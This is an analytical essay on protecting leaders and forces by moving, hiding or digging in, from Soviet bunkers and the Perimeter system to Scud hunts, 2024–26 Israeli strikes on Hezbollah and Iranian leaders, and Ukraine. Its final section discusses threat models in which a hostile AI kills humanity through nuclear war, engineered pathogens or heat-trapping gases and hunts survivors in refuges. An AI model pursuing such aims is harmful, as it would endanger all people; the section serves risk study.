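The three largest complexes were at Sharapovo and Chekhov, south of Moscow, and at Chaadayevka, about 390 miles from the capital. The CIA thought Sharapovo was for the Defence Council, the small group of party and government leaders who would direct a war, and Chekhov for the General Staff. Builders started both in the late 1950s and kept enlarging them from the early 1970s. Chaadayevka was probably the national reserve command post. Its recreation centre had a theatre that would have cost nearly $4 million to build in the United States.

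Nobody outside the Soviet government knew how deep the main shelters were. In 1983 American analysts revised their estimate of Sharapovo's depth to about 100 metres (330 feet) and judged Sharapovo and Chekhov "much less vulnerable" than they had thought. Five years later Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci described complexes "hundreds of meters deep, with subways under several cities", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Building Bunkers in Key Cities*.

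Carlucci was presenting the 1988 edition of *Soviet Military Power*, a public Pentagon report. The Los Angeles Times' *Underground Shelters Built for Soviet Leaders* says the report described shelters for the whole Politburo, the Central Committee and the chiefs of the Ministry of Defence and the KGB. Carlucci said the Pentagon had only recently been able to analyse the programme's full extent, so the larger figure may reflect better evidence. But the report also helped the Pentagon argue for defence spending, and the 1983 estimate deserves more trust because it was written for officials with access to the underlying intelligence.

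Russian evidence confirms only part of this. A former command post about 65 metres beneath Moscow's Taganka district, now a museum, shows that the Soviet military built deep posts under the capital. The museum provides little information about the depth or strength of the larger complexes outside the city.

Moscow also had the world's only working missile defence system, which the Soviet Union was upgrading to the 100 interceptors that the 1972 treaty allowed. The CIA expected a large attack to overwhelm it easily. But the defenders could have let most warheads through and saved their interceptors for those aimed at leadership bunkers. If each interceptor stopped one warhead, an attacker would have needed 164 warheads instead of 64 to destroy the top command's posts. The 1985 edition of *Soviet Military Power* describes this as layered defence, in which each kind of protection makes up for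 weaknesses in the others. The first layer was a Soviet strike on American missiles before launch.

### Bunkers beneath holiday camps

From the early 1960s, Soviet planners also put command posts at sites with ordinary peacetime uses. They preferred rest homes, sanatoriums and Pioneer camps (summer camps for children) because these stood in wooded countryside and had their own water and beds. By 1980 the country had roughly 56,000 such places. Planners also used rural schools, and at least one republic adopted a standard design for a school with a command post underneath.

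An attacker had to work out which few hundred of the Soviet command posts mattered. The CIA admitted that it had located only a small percentage of the posts. Its calculations of what an attack would require used 115 facilities, about one in seven of the minimum it believed existed. The United States could have attacked all 115 with 460 warheads, four for each, but more than 700 other posts would have remained. The analysts still thought that losing the known sites and their communications "could have a serious effect", especially around Moscow.

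Many of the hidden posts had little protection against blast. An ordinary basement cuts the radiation dose from fallout to about a twentieth. The analysts considered this enough for officials to keep working if no warhead was aimed at their post.

The posts could not move, so each emigrant who described a camp with a bunker under it permanently reduced that site's protection. American analysts found many more sites in the few years before 1983.

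Soviet ministries made their sites somewhat easier for American intelligence to find by choosing camps they already owned, often closer to likely targets than the rules recommended. In 1980 the government required new sites to be at least 180 kilometres from Moscow. Both Soviet intelligence services used agents to look for American leaders' bunkers, and a former KGB official told Time that spies watched for late-night activity at the Pentagon.

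### Leaving Moscow in time

Like Britain's PYTHON groups, most Soviet officials had to leave the cities before an attack. Soviet planners expected a period of tension, and probably a conventional war, to come first. As the armed forces raised their readiness, ministries would send advance parties to the rural posts, open the posts, and then transfer command to them. Duty shifts would stay in city bunkers until the last moment. The CIA concluded that most leaders would probably survive a large American attack if they had even a few hours' warning.

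A surprise attack would have left Soviet leaders no time to travel to the bunkers at Sharapovo and Chekhov. Informants described a secret underground railway from the Kremlin to both sites, and other lines to an airfield and the air defence headquarters. The analysts included these reports without vouching for all the details. Chekhov is about 40 miles from the Kremlin, so a train averaging 40 miles an hour would have taken an hour to get there, much longer than a missile's flight.

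Leaders caught in Moscow would have used the bunkers beside their offices or under their homes. Moscow is some 400 miles from the nearest sea, while Washington is about 110 miles from the open ocean, so Soviet leaders would have had more warning of a submarine attack. An American submarine missile on a normal trajectory would have allowed them perhaps 15 to 20 minutes, roughly twice what Washington could expect. That was enough time to take a lift down to a shelter, but hardly enough to drive to an airfield and fly clear of it.

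The CIA believed that if Moscow could no longer give orders, the country's 16 military districts, each under a general, could take over within their own areas. Each district also had a council that included a senior party official. The central leadership could send Politburo members to sit on these councils, which would have spread its authority around the country without handing it entirely to the army.

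### Command posts on the move

The Soviet Union had command posts in aircraft, trains and road vehicles, mainly for the highest leaders. In the 1980s it converted four Il-86 airliners into command posts, its nearest equivalent to the American 747s. American analysts thought that the mobile posts of 1983 held too few people, had weak communications, could not operate for long and could not store or process enough data. These were also the main complaints about the EC-135.

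Trains suited the Soviet Union better than the United States. The Soviet network was huge and carried most of the country's freight, so a command train that left early would have had many routes and plenty of other trains to hide among.

The CIA noticed that the Soviet Union was putting more emphasis on mobile posts, both at the top and throughout the armed forces. It expected this to continue as American weapons improved, "especially for some of the top national leaders". But it doubted the Soviet Union could manage a war from vehicles alone, so it expected fixed posts to remain the basis of the system.

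This division of labour fits the theory of mobility better than the scale of the bunkers suggests. The few people needed to send an order were getting vehicles, while the bunkers were for the tens of thousands needed to run the country.

### Perimeter

A leader who survived an attack still had to get orders out. In the early missile years, the General Staff sent launch orders to missile units over the general military communications system (Podvig, 2025). By 1983 the Soviet Union had added reserve telephone exchanges, a separate KGB network and buried cables that avoided the cities, but it expected a nuclear attack to damage them all.

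The most unusual Soviet system was Perimeter, which used a rocket carrying a radio transmitter instead of a bomb. Engineers presented a preliminary design in December 1975, according to Military Review's *System "Perimeter"*. They used a version of the MR-UR100 intercontinental missile and had to keep its radio payload pointing in a constant direction in space. The government later asked for a rocket whose signals could also reach missile submarines, long-range aircraft, and air force and navy command posts. In a November 1984 test, a signal from the rocket launched a heavy missile at Baikonur, and the system entered service in January 1985.

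Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on Perimeter, described its operation after the Cold War. In outline, it worked like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on, which gave advance permission to retaliate under set conditions. In normal times it stayed off.
2. Sensors looked for the light, ground shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
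3. The system checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, the decision stayed with the leaders.
4. If the links were dead and the sensors had detected explosions, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep, hardened bunker.
5. The officers launched the command rockets, which flew over the country and broadcast the order to fire.

In Yarynich's account of Perimeter, junior officers with little information about what had happened outside would have made the final decision to launch the missiles. Popular accounts often describe the system instead as a machine that would have launched them by itself.

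The American radio rockets of 1967 did a similar job, but someone had to survive to load the message into them. With Perimeter, the Soviet leadership could prepare the order before an attack, and it could still go out if they were killed. This was a narrow form of the predelegation that American officials had debated in the 1960s. It let the duty crew carry out one prepared response under stated conditions, without giving soldiers the party's general authority over the armed forces.

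Yarynich argued that Perimeter made war by mistake less likely because a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that a real attack would still be answered. Waiting was also part of at least one Soviet definition of *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, a term often translated as launch on warning. By that definition, the strike was ordered after the first enemy warheads had landed and before the rest arrived. The first explosions would supply the "definite proof" that General Power had said an American president would want, but the command system had to survive them. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* states that only forces already on alert could respond to a surprise attack, and that a more robust command network would make their retaliation more feasible.

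Yarynich's argument is persuasive for a false alarm from a radar or satellite. It is weaker for a smaller disaster, such as a nuclear accident or a single explosion during a communications failure, when the system might have authorized the duty officers to fire and they had no one to consult. The American Bomb Alarm System had a much simpler task and still suffered outages and false alarms. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not deter an American attack on the leadership during the Cold War. The command rockets stood in fixed silos too, and an enemy who identified all the silos could have targeted them. But the rockets needed to survive only for minutes, while a government bunker had to last for weeks.

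Russian officials have confirmed that Perimeter exists, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in operation. The wider command network may have been less dependable. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* reports that the briefcases that passed warnings to the president and his military chiefs fell into disrepair, and that the central system sometimes slipped into a neutral mode in which it could not send commands. Russian officials denied that control was weakening.

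### American plans to destroy the bunkers

American planners responded to the bunkers by targeting them. In July 1980, weeks after ordering better protection for the presidency, President Carter signed PD-59, a directive that put more weight on striking Soviet military forces and the leadership's means of control. The idea was that Soviet leaders might accept terrible losses among their people but would hesitate to start a war they could not survive themselves.

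An obvious objection to killing the Soviet leadership was that nobody might be left who could agree to stop fighting. Perimeter made this objection stronger than American planners in 1980 knew, because destroying the General Staff and its communications would have met one of the conditions for launching the command rockets.

The CIA considered land-based missiles and long-range cruise missiles the main threat to Soviet bunkers. It thought the United States could destroy most of the bunkers if it found them, although nearly all the hardened underground ones would take several powerful, accurate weapons. Sharapovo and Chekhov, it wrote, "would present a difficult targeting problem". Even if they were hundreds of metres deep, they would have been much shallower than McNamara's proposed bunker. But his engineers were planning for bombs of 100 megatons or more, while the largest American bomb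 of the 1980s, the B53, yielded nine megatons.

A nuclear explosion on the surface releases most of its energy into the air. A bomb that buries itself a few metres before exploding sends far more of its energy into the ground as shock. The US National Research Council concluded in 2005 that such a bomb can destroy the same deep target with a fifteenth to a twenty-fifth of the yield. The B61-11, a bomb with a hardened casing, took over the B53's role in 1997. Its reported yield is up to about 400 kilotons, which would have the same effect on a deep target as a surface explosion of 6 to 10 megatons.

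Such a bomb could probably destroy the shallow bunkers that made up most of the Soviet system. Whether it could destroy a shelter 100 metres down would depend on the rock and how close the bomb landed. A shelter several hundred metres down in hard rock might survive, though an attacker could still bury its entrances and wreck its antennas. The Pentagon wanted a stronger nuclear penetrator in the early 2000s, but Congress resisted and the government dropped the project in 2005.

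Russia kept building underground after the Soviet Union collapsed. In the 1990s American officials watched construction at two mountains in the Urals, Yamantau and Kosvinsky, but Russia never fully explained the purpose of the work. The Washington Free Beacon's *Russia Building New Underground Nuclear Command Posts* later reported further construction but gave few details of the new sites. Analysts it cited suggested that the United States respond with deeper-penetrating nuclear bombs or low-yield weapons for precise strikes.

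## Finding moving launchers and buried headquarters since 1991

The Cold War ended without a nuclear attack to test its bunkers and command aircraft. But since 1991, several armed forces have hunted moving missile launchers and buried headquarters with non-nuclear weapons that can land within a few metres of their aim point. With that accuracy, an attacker mainly needed the target's location and, for a bunker, a bomb that could penetrate deep enough.

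These wars are better evidence about finding targets in a nuclear war than about destroying them. A conventional bomb has to land almost on top of a truck to destroy it, while a nuclear warhead could destroy it by exploding miles away. A nuclear attacker could therefore use older or less precise information about a launcher's location, and could also destroy deeper bunkers.

### The Scud hunt of 1991

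During the Gulf War, Iraq fired 88 modified Scuds, Soviet-designed ballistic missiles, at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. The missiles had small warheads and a CEP of more than a mile. American leaders worried about them mainly because Israeli retaliation could have driven the Arab states out of the coalition. The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), which drew on the records of individual missions, is the fullest account of the search for the launchers.

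Coalition aircraft made about 1,460 strikes on Iraq's missile forces. Nearly half hit fixed launch sites or places where a launcher might be hidden, such as culverts and motorway bridges, and another 30 percent hit factories and other infrastructure. Only about 215 were attacks on what crews took to be mobile launchers. On roughly 1,000 other flights, crews searched for launchers but bombed something else.

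Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed another 9 to 11. Iraq had probably started the war with about 30. After the war it declared 19. United Nations inspectors destroyed ten of these and confirmed that the Iraqis had destroyed the rest. According to the survey, the coalition may have destroyed a handful during the war, but there was no indisputable proof that aircraft on their own had destroyed any.

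Iraq seems to have moved most of its mobile launchers out of their bases by the end of August 1990, more than four months before the bombing began. On the first night coalition aircraft attacked the fixed launch sites, which Iraq never used, and the first missiles hit Israel a night later. According to RAND's *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (2001), Soviet crews took up to 90 minutes to set up and fire a Scud, but the Iraqis had cut this to less than 30. Iraqi crews received their orders by landline or courier, so there was little radio traffic to intercept. UN observers on the ground could not tell some of the Iraqi decoys from real launchers at more than 25 yards, and most coalition pilots were looking from nearly three miles up.

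More than 80 percent of the launches took place at night, when they were visible from far away. Even so, RAND reports that aircrews saw a launcher or its missile on 42 occasions but were able to attack on only 8 of them. Time's *The Great Scud Hunt* says some launcher crews drove off within six minutes of firing. If an aircraft arrived ten minutes after a truck had left at 30 miles an hour, the truck could have been anywhere in an area of 78 square miles. The survey found that even one square mile was usually too much for an F-15E crew to search successfully, and a truck at that speed could be anywhere in an area that size after little more than a minute.

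The hunt still had some effect. Iraq fired 33 missiles in the first week, or 4.7 a day, and then averaged 1.5 a day for the rest of the war, although the rate rose somewhat towards the end. Hiding reduced the number of missiles Iraq could fire. It would hamper a command post more, because a command post has to keep receiving reports and sending orders, while a launcher can sit silently under a bridge for most of the day.

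About 280 strikes shut down Iraq's electricity supply, most of it within a night or two, because power stations are large and do not move. The coalition's bombs were also accurate enough to hit the launchers, but its information about them was several minutes out of date. A nuclear attacker could have used information that old. If a warhead could destroy a truck from five miles away, one would have covered the whole 78 square miles.

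### Iran's launchers in 2025 and 2026

Israel fought Iran for 12 days in June 2025, and again, alongside the United States, from 28 February 2026 until a deal that June. Iran kept many of its missiles in tunnels and sent them out on trucks to fire. The American foreign policy institute FPRI (2025) explains that this system broke down in the first war because Iran's air defences could not protect the trucks as they came out. Israeli aircraft hit launchers in the open and bombed the tunnel entrances, trapping the missiles still inside.

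Fabian Hoffmann's *Race to the Bottom* (2026) calls the air campaign against Iran arguably the first to hit mobile launchers in large numbers. He thinks much of its success probably came from knowing before the war where Iran stored its launchers. If so, the Iranian crews lacked the main advantage of the Iraqi crews in 1991, who had left their bases months earlier and whom the coalition had lost track of.

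In 2026 Iran spread launchers across the country and hid them in barns, in thickets and under bridges. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) describes how a crew that drove out to fire could be killed within minutes if it failed to evade the drones and satellites above. The American military reported that Iranian launches had fallen by 86 percent after four days of war, according to The Jerusalem Post.

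The number of launchers destroyed was harder to establish. The Israeli air force claimed more than 300. *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (The Express Tribune, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Israel's estimate of Iran's launchers had hardly changed after a week of heavy bombing. In April, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN on a more cautious American assessment, which Ynetnews' *Iran still has half its missile launchers despite weeks of strikes* compared with the Israeli one. By May, American estimates of what Iran retained were higher, at about 75 percent in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and 70 percent in The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal*.

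| Date in 2026 | Whose estimate | Share of Iran's launchers left |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Israeli military | about a third |
| Early April | Israeli officials | about 25 percent, leaving out buried launchers |
| Early April | American intelligence | about half, possibly including buried launchers |
| May | American intelligence | 70 to 75 percent of mobile launchers |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. A launcher behind a collapsed tunnel entrance cannot fire, but it may be undamaged, and Iran began digging its launchers out. By May it could again use 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). Ben Ari (2026) reports in a Hebrew-language article for Ynet that in November American officials believed Iran still had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, at least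 half of its pre-war stock.

The attackers of 2026 found Iran's launchers much more quickly than the coalition had found Iraq's in 1991, and they sharply reduced Iran's fire. *Square Peg in a Round Hole* (2026), an essay that compares the Scud hunt with the Allied bombing of German V-weapon sites in the Second World War, therefore goes a little too far in suggesting that aircraft will always struggle against mobile missiles. But the attackers had less success in destroying launchers permanently, chiefly because Iran could put them under rock. A missile force can spend a week sealed in a tunnel and then dig itself out, but a command post that was cut off for the first week of a nuclear war would have failed at its job.

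Iran had weaker intelligence than its enemies but still hit targets that could not move. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) lists strikes on radars, satellite communications and important aircraft at American bases in five Gulf countries. The parked aircraft were as exposed as the president's command aircraft had been at Andrews.

### Two bunkers, in Beirut and Tehran

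On 27 September 2024 Israel killed Hassan Nasrallah, the leader of the Lebanese armed movement Hezbollah, in a headquarters 40 feet beneath the southern suburbs of Beirut. Ynetnews' *In the heart of Dahieh* reports that ten jets dropped 83 one-ton bombs with hardened casings. The air force had planned to use about half as many, but the defence minister insisted on doubling it to make sure. Israel had spent months working out how to time the explosions so that each would clear the way for the next, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by L'Orient Today.

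Israeli spies had been collecting information about Hezbollah for two decades. They had recruited people to plant listening devices in its bunkers, The Jerusalem Post reports. In September agents also placed devices near the headquarters, and these guided the bombs to it, according to L'Orient Today's *How Israeli spies infiltrated Nasrallah’s hideout*. Israel learned of the meeting only hours before it began, but it had already prepared an attack on that bunker.

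Nasrallah's aides urged him to move somewhere safer that day, but he refused because he did not think Israel wanted a full-scale war. Leaving would probably have saved him that evening, since the guidance devices and the bombing plan would have been useless elsewhere, but it might not have protected him for long. Al-Quds' *Behind the dismantling of Hezbollah are decades of Israeli intelligence* (2024) quotes the New York Times as saying that Israel had been "tracking his every move" for years.

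Nine months later, on 16 June 2025, Israel attacked a deeper bunker, 100 feet below a mountainside in western Tehran. Iran's Supreme National Security Council, which includes the president and senior commanders, was holding an emergency meeting there. According to a New York Times investigation carried by Deccan Herald, only the people attending knew the time and place. They carried no mobile phones, but their bodyguards did, and Israel had hacked those phones and tracked them to the meeting.

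Israeli jets dropped six bombs soon after it began. Daily Alert, a digest of the same investigation, says the strike killed guards outside the bunker but nobody inside. President Masoud Pezeshkian, who hurt his leg, found a gap in the debris and dug with his hands until everyone could crawl out.

Depth probably saved the people in the Tehran bunker, which was 100 feet down, compared with 40 feet in Beirut. But Israel also used only six bombs in Tehran and 83 in Beirut, so the smaller attack might have failed even at 40 feet, and the larger one might have succeeded at 100. Still, Israel killed no one in the Tehran command post even though it knew the location and bombed accurately, so hardening can work against conventional weapons even after concealment has failed.

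Meeting at a secret site chosen for the occasion did not protect the council. The leaders' guards carried phones that Israel was tracking, so Israel knew the leaders' current location even when they moved.

After Israel's first strikes that month, Iran ordered its leaders' bodyguards to carry only walkie-talkies, but some disobeyed, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel targeted top Iranian leaders by hacking, tracing their bodyguards’ phones*. Fear of assassination had also led Iran to surround its leaders with more people, each of whom could reveal their location. An Israeli official said of the large escorts, "Using so many bodyguards is a weakness that we imposed on them".

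### The killing of Ali Khamenei

Israel began the war of 2026 by killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several of the country's top commanders in an attack in central Tehran on the morning of 28 February. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026) gives a detailed account from anonymous Israeli officials, who had some reason to advertise their skill.

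Khamenei was on an above-ground floor of his residence. Tunnels and bunkers lay beneath the compound, including one that the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat (2026) puts as much as 35 metres (about 115 feet) underground. A senior Israeli official said nobody could explain why he had not used it. Iran had days of warning that an attack was likely, because negotiations had broken down and American forces had gathered within reach.

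Israel had been following meetings between Khamenei and his closest advisers for much of the previous year. They met almost every week, sometimes in different places. When Israel learned that they had moved a meeting from the evening of 28 February to the morning, it changed the time of the attack. Its aircraft had to fly for two hours to get there. Someone driving at 30 miles an hour could have travelled 60 miles in that time, but Khamenei had a meeting to attend and a predictable routine, so the information about where he would be stayed good for the whole flight.

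Israel drew on Iranian informants, hacked street cameras and payment systems, and guards' phones. Iran had routed the country's internet traffic through a few central points so the government could cut it off during unrest. By breaking into those points, Israel could collect the messages of guards, advisers and relatives. A new AI system then searched this material for clues to where leaders were and how they lived. Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist at an Israeli research institute, said that much of the data had always been available but impossible to process.

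Israel had also broken into Iranian databases that listed emergency headquarters and the places where leaders would go in an attack. This would have undermined an Iranian version of Britain's PYTHON plan. Scattering the leaders would still have forced Israel to make many strikes instead of one, and some would probably have lived. A leader who went somewhere not on any list, without his usual guards, would have had a better chance of surviving.

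It is less clear whether the bunker would have saved Khamenei. Israeli intelligence knew where it was and made it a target in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Khamenei’s bunker reportedly included blast-resistant room as missile protection*. The bunker was 35 metres deep, slightly deeper than the one that withstood six bombs in 2025, but Israel could have attacked again with more bombs.

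Moving a short distance during an attack might not be enough to survive it. In June 2025 Israel killed Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded Iran's missile forces, after he walked from an office to a nearby apartment. Officials said the missiles changed course in flight to follow him. In the Cold War, a moving target could use a missile's flight time to get away, but it loses that advantage against a missile that can follow it.

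Some Iranian leaders escaped. In early March Israel bombed the building in Qom where the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, were expected to meet. They met online instead, and none of them was hurt. Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who succeeded him, survived the first strike with serious injuries, partly because he had gone into the garden. He has since lived in near isolation for his protection, which leaves him poorly placed to command, like the occupants of a deep bunker with no antennas. An Israeli official said he makes decisions only "from time to time".

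By the end of March, Israel had counted more than 250 senior Iranian officials killed. Al-Monitor's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026) describes how Iran quickly replaced them and kept fighting. A command can therefore survive even when its leaders cannot hide, if it has enough successors. But replacing leaders takes days, and an American president in the Cold War might have had only minutes.

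### Command posts in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has tested ordinary military headquarters, which have to direct thousands of troops every day. In 2022, Russian headquarters were often large, stayed in one place for long periods and sent many radio messages. Ukrainian forces located them from intercepted signals, checked the positions with drones and then fired artillery or rockets. They repeatedly struck the airfield at Chornobaivka, near Kherson, where Russian commanders had set up headquarters. In April 2022, Ukraine's military intelligence service said a strike on a forward headquarters of Russia's 49th Army had killed two generals.

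Moving did not always protect a headquarters. American officials said in May 2022 that they were giving Ukraine the locations of Russian mobile headquarters, which moved often. A headquarters that transmits as soon as it arrives reveals its new location to the enemy each time. Phone calls could also reveal a position. Russia's defence ministry blamed soldiers' calls for a strike on a barracks at Makiivka on New Year's Day 2023, in which it said 89 soldiers died.

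After American rocket launchers with a range of about 50 miles reached Ukraine in mid-2022, Russia moved many headquarters farther back. The Russian and Ukrainian armies also split their headquarters into smaller groups, put them in basements and placed antennas some distance from the staff. The US Army has since trained with command posts that fit into a few vehicles and can pack up quickly. A smaller post is harder to find even when it doesn't move, because it sends fewer signals and has fewer vehicles coming and going.

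### What decided each case

The attackers had accurate weapons in every case, so accuracy cannot explain why some attacks succeeded and others failed. The table gives the factor that seems to have mattered most.

| Target | How the attacker located it | Result | Would moving have helped? | Deciding factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi launchers, 1991 | Saw the launch | No proven kills from the air | Yes, and it did | Information minutes out of date |
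| Iranian launchers, 2025–26 | Known bases, drones, satellites | Many hit or buried; most in use again by May 2026 | Only if they left early and stayed hidden | Fresh information, then rock |
| Beirut bunker, 2024 | Spies and planted devices | Nasrallah killed | Probably, that day | Leaks |
| Tehran bunker, 2025 | Guards' phones | Everyone inside survived | No, the phones would have followed | Leaks, then depth |
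| Khamenei's compound, 2026 | Informants, hacked devices, routine | Khamenei killed | Yes, to an unlisted place without tracked phones | Leaks |
| Russian headquarters, from 2022 | Radio signals and drones | Repeated hits | Partly, if they transmitted less | Fresh information |

Only the Iraqi launchers clearly support the claim that mobility protects a target from an accurate attacker, and they were also the targets the attacker knew least about beforehand. The leaders who died in Beirut and Tehran were mostly stationary, which also fits the claim. But the 2025 bunker strike shows that changing location achieves little when the attacker is tracking someone in the group.

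### Can sensors and AI end the advantage of moving?

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press had argued years earlier, in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), that computers have weakened both of the main ways to protect nuclear weapons, hardening and concealment. Hardening protects less against more accurate missiles, as the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group had calculated in 1960, and better remote sensing undercuts the concealment on which mobile forces depend. They note that sensors have become more varied, record finer detail, observe for longer and send their data faster. On this view, mobility was the better choice only while mobile forces were hard to find.

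AI has since made it easier to search what the sensors collect. This Is Beirut's *Has Iran Been Militarily Exposed?* cites security experts who say that constant satellite coverage, newer airborne sensors and AI-assisted analysis have greatly shortened the time between spotting a launcher and striking it. The rapid fall in Iranian launches in 2026 is consistent with this, but the attackers also had drones over Iran around the clock, so it is hard to say how much AI contributed. There is better evidence that AI helps in tracking leaders, because people, unlike a truck in a barn, leave a trail of calls, payments and camera images.

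AI would also have to distinguish launchers from large numbers of ordinary trucks. Suppose a country has 100,000 heavy vehicles, of which 30 are launchers, and a program correctly identifies 95 percent of the launchers but also flags 1 percent of the other vehicles. It would flag about 28 launchers and 1,000 other vehicles. Only about one alert in 36 would be correct, and good decoys would lower that share further. An attacker could avoid this problem by following a launcher from a known base, but would have to keep it in sight the whole time.

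That is difficult in practice. According to The Jerusalem Post, senior Israeli officers said in 2026 that tunnels made launchers harder to detect and destroy, and bad weather and a shortage of available aircraft threatened to slow the response. Radar satellites can see through cloud, but an opponent can jam them. Israel and the United States could keep drones above Iran only because they had destroyed most of its air defences. Nobody could expect to do the same to Russia's or China's before a nuclear war, because the attempt might start one.

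Snyder and Pelopidas (2018) challenged Lieber and Press in *New Era or New Error?*, part of a published exchange. A different reply is that attacking the weapons remains unattractive even though they are becoming easier to find. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a paper for a 2023 symposium in Japan, sets out the optimists' view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly. An attacker who was fairly sure of destroying every missile would still risk losing cities if he was wrong.

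A nuclear attacker would also have to find all the launchers and headquarters at about the same time. In conventional wars the attacker can come back the next day, and a target he misses does limited harm. Even then, the few targets he misses may be enough for the defender. By one estimate that RAND cites, North Vietnam needed only 15 trucks a day to supply its forces in the south, and 450 American sorties a day could not stop that many. An attacker may also not know what he has missed. When the Gulf War began, the coalition's target list included two Iraqi nuclear sites, and UN inspectors later found 21.

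An attacker who must find every target has a much harder task against a large missile force than against a small group of command posts. If he has a 95 percent chance of locating each of 30 launchers, and the searches are independent, his chance of locating all 30 at once is about 21 percent. For four command posts, as in the American system of 1962, it is 81 percent. A stolen list of wartime headquarters, like those Israel read in Iran's databases, could reveal all four without a search.

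## Would moving, hiding or digging in protect people from a hostile AI?

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do almost any mental work at least as well as a person. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, take the remark from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. Sutskever expected governments everywhere to want the technology for themselves, so the bunker would have protected scientists from other people, who were also the threat that Cold War bunkers were built against.

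Others expect the danger to come from AI itself. The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that some employees of Anthropic, another leading developer, have been scouting remote land for private refuges. It also reports that foundations linked to FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in 2022, discussed but never carried out the idea of buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru and building bunkers there in case a catastrophe killed between 50 and 99.99 percent of humanity.

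Rob Price describes a much cheaper shelter in a Business Insider article that the Chinese site Huxiu republished in October 2026. An AI safety researcher using the name Henry planned to buy an indoor grow tent, stack several high-grade filters in front of its air intake and stock the tent with supplies. Raised air pressure inside would stop germs leaking in. He expected to pay less than $10,000, including three years' food. A company called Fonix was offering ready-made shelters for $39,000.

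A refuge is a place or group prepared so that some people survive a global catastrophe and can rebuild. Its chances depend heavily on the threat. Henry's tent might well protect him from a germ designed by an AI, but it would be useless against an AI that was trying to find him.

### If nothing looks for the survivors

Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, argues that a refuge makes a difference only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they then help civilisation recover when people outside could not have managed it without them. Many catastrophes don't meet these conditions, either because they are too small, which he calls "underkill", or because they also kill the people in the refuge, which he calls "overkill".

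A 2025 RAND study examined whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, but not whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it.

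Nuclear weapons probably would not kill everyone. The team thought that people were too numerous and too spread out for that, even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads and fallout and a nuclear winter followed the explosions. A refuge would help its occupants much as Cold War planners intended. They would need to shelter from fallout for only weeks, because the radiation fades, but a nuclear winter would require a much longer supply of food.

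Disease worried the team more. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. The AI's main obstacle would be communities that cut themselves off once they saw what was happening.

There is some evidence from pandemics that isolation works. Turchin and Green point out in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that quarantines kept New Caledonia and American Samoa free of deaths from the 1918 influenza. Isolation is harder to keep up for long. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Pandemic Refuges* examines China and Western Australia, which both had a strong will to keep COVID-19 from spreading. While the paper was under review, China was struggling to contain Omicron and Western Australia decided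 to reopen its borders. Both had governments and supply lines that a small refuge would lack.

Beckstead doubts that any pandemic would leave the people in a purpose-built refuge as the only survivors, because more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples already live apart from everyone else and infecting them would take a special effort. Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, reply that he underestimates artificial pandemics, which could involve several diseases released together to kill everyone. Beckstead acknowledges that an attacker might spray isolated peoples from aircraft, or design a disease that animals carry to them. Both methods involve hunting people down, so his doubt is most justified when nobody is trying to do that.

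In one of RAND's scenarios, an AI could kill people in refuges without having to find them. A few hundred million tons of certain industrial gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, could make the whole planet too hot to live on. These gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Beckstead says government and private shelters generally hold no more than about a year's food, and even Henry's three years' supply would run out long before the gases cleared.

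### If the AI searches for them

Beckstead argues that refuges would be of little use against runaway AI or an alien invasion, because so powerful an enemy could probably destroy any survivors easily. Turchin and Green take the same view of a malicious superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, which they say would always have more than enough power to kill everyone. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* calls all other efforts at resilience meaningless if humanity goes extinct. That is true, but it does not settle whether refuges are worth having, since their purpose is to keep a catastrophe from causing extinction.

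The better argument is that people in a refuge have to choose their defences in advance, and a more capable searcher can then take its time looking for whatever they overlooked. The council that met in a secret Tehran bunker in 2025 left its phones behind, but its guards brought theirs. An AI could look for such mistakes in many places at once.

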